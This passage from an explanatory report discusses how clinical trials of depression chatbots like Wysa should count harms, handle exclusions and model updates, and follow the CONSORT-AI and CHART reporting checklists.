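### Counting harm

Some depressed people will get worse or have a crisis during any trial, with or without a chatbot, so researchers have to count these events in the same way in every group. According to ISRCTN, the researchers in the NHS trial instead planned to count Wysa users whom the app identified for escalation, and control patients who went to an emergency department or used out-of-hours services. A difference between those two counts would mean very little, because the app may flag a worrying sentence from someone who is in no danger, and a Wysa user may go to hospital without telling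 the app.

The trial should track emergency visits, self-harm and suicide attempts for every participant, using medical records where possible. The researchers should also register a definition of worsening, such as a rise of 5 points or more on the PHQ-9. An average can hide this harm, because a chatbot may help most users while making a few considerably worse.

The FDA committee also worried that users might form unhealthy attachments to a chatbot. To study dependence, researchers could ask people in every group how much time they spend with any chatbot, whether they feel distressed when they can't use it, and whether they see friends less or have put off treatment. Researchers should ask again after the program ends, when dependence would be easiest to notice.

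People whom the app harms may be the first to leave a trial. Participants in the NHS trial could withdraw if they felt that Wysa was making their symptoms worse. If nobody contacts them afterwards, the final scores will leave out people whom the app may have harmed. Researchers can ask participants at the start for permission to follow them up even if they stop using the app.

A trial without any serious events can still be compatible with a worrying amount of harm. Suppose a chatbot causes a crisis in 3% of users. The chance that 100 users would all avoid one is:

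(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A true rate of 3% is therefore about the highest that remains plausible after 100 users without an event. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of users

Campellone and colleagues reported no serious adverse events among the 81 people who received their generative version. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 users without an event, far more than a typical trial enrolls, so a company would have to keep monitoring after launch.

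Common harms are easier to study but still require large groups. If 5% of people got worse with usual care and 10% with the chatbot, a trial would need about 430 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial designed around an average benefit of 0.25 standard deviations would be too small to detect that difference reliably.

### Whom did past trials leave out?

Safety results apply only to the kinds of people who took part, and most trials have excluded the people at greatest risk. The NHS trial had an especially long list of exclusions. According to the ISRCTN registry, it excluded anyone with thoughts of suicide, a PHQ-9 score above 15, recent psychosis, a personality disorder, autism or ADHD. It also excluded people whom the NHS talking therapy service had failed to help before, and people who had been in specialist mental health care in the past two years.

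Kuta and colleagues accepted only native English speakers who were not in treatment for a psychiatric condition. Campellone and colleagues were somewhat less strict. They excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent.

These exclusions protect participants, and an ethics committee may insist on them. But thoughts of suicide are one of the nine symptoms on the PHQ-9, so a trial that excludes everyone who has them misses many people with depression. Those people can still download the app once it is public. A trial meant to support a claim about depression should at least follow the less strict rule, with a clinician on call and a safety plan for each person at risk. If it still excludes severe depression, the company should limit its claim to mild and moderate cases.

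### What if the model changes during the trial?

With a year of recruitment and a year of follow-up, the trial would take two years, and companies update generative chatbots much more often than that. The model can change even within a day. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, free users in the ChatGPT group started with GPT-4o and switched automatically to the smaller GPT-4o mini when they reached their message limit. The people who talked most therefore probably got more of the weaker model, which would make it hard to tell whether more use brought more benefit.

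The simplest solution is for the company to keep the same model, instructions and safety filters until the last participant has finished treatment. A company that runs its own copy of the model can do this itself, but one that rents the model needs the supplier to promise not to withdraw it.

If the company can't freeze the program, it should log which version produced each reply. The researchers can then compare people who joined after an update with control patients who joined in the same period. The overall result would be an average across versions and might not describe any one of them well.

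The company can also re-test each new version on a fixed set of conversations. Before their trial, Campellone and colleagues had testers play 42 invented users, each with a history, a current mood and three negative thoughts. Testers could repeat those conversations after every update to check whether the chatbot still completes the exercises and avoids medical advice. This would catch obvious faults, but it couldn't measure the chatbot's effect on mood because the users are invented. After a major change, only another trial, perhaps comparing the old and new versions, can show whether the benefit remains.

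Regulators face the same problem after a product is on sale. The FDA can agree in advance to a list of planned changes, called a predetermined change control plan, so the company needs no new application for each one. For programs that adapt, the FDA would look at how specific the plan is, what limits apply to automatic updates and how the company will track performance. In its slides, the FDA (2025) asks how specific such a plan can be for generative AI. A company can describe a new safety filter precisely, but it may have little idea how its supplier's next model will respond to a depressed person.

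### What should the published report contain?

CONSORT is the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) has 30 items, including where readers can find the registration, protocol, statistical plan and data. With these, readers could have resolved many of the doubts about the early Woebot and Wysa studies.

CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the CONSORT reporting guidelines, adds 14 items for reports of AI trials, such as which version the researchers tested. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, which introduced it, describes such details as critical for evaluating or repeating a trial. SPIRIT-AI, a companion checklist for trial protocols, also covers the version (*Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*).

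Researchers often don't report which version they tested. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 trials of medical AI, seven of them on chatbots, in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*. The median trial complied with 90% of the full reporting checklist, but only 20% of trials reported the version, and only 31% met the item on access to the full protocol. A trial can therefore score well overall but omit the version, without which its result can't be applied to the current product.

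CHART is a newer checklist for studies in which researchers put health questions to a generative chatbot and grade its answers. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) states that CHART does not cover randomised trials. Until there are versions for other designs, it advises researchers to use CHART with the guideline for their type of study, which for a trial is CONSORT. CHART is still useful here because it includes the model's name, version and release date, and the full text of the prompts. A therapy chatbot's standing instructions may affect its behaviour as much as the choice of model does. *Persuasive chatbot-based interventions for depression* gives recommendations specific to depression chatbots, which cover the program's therapeutic functions as well as its technical details.

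These checklists cover how researchers report a trial but not how they design it, so a two-week comparison with a waiting list could still comply with every item.

### Is anyone running such a trial?

No current registered trial appears to meet all of these conditions. The need for a large sample doesn't fully explain this. In *A Digital Depression Treatment Program for Adults Treated in Primary Care*, Dahne, Wahlquist and colleagues (2025) randomised 649 adults with at least moderate symptoms of depression to three groups. Their program was meant for the same kind of patient, though it was not a chatbot. The Kai and Mindsurf trials were even larger, but they did not require participants to have a diagnosis.

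Researchers have met most of the other conditions in separate trials. Adding the diagnostic interviews and the long follow-up would be expensive. A company has little reason to pay for them when it can sell a wellness app without any trial, and a public funder may hesitate to spend two years testing a program that its maker could replace before the results come out.
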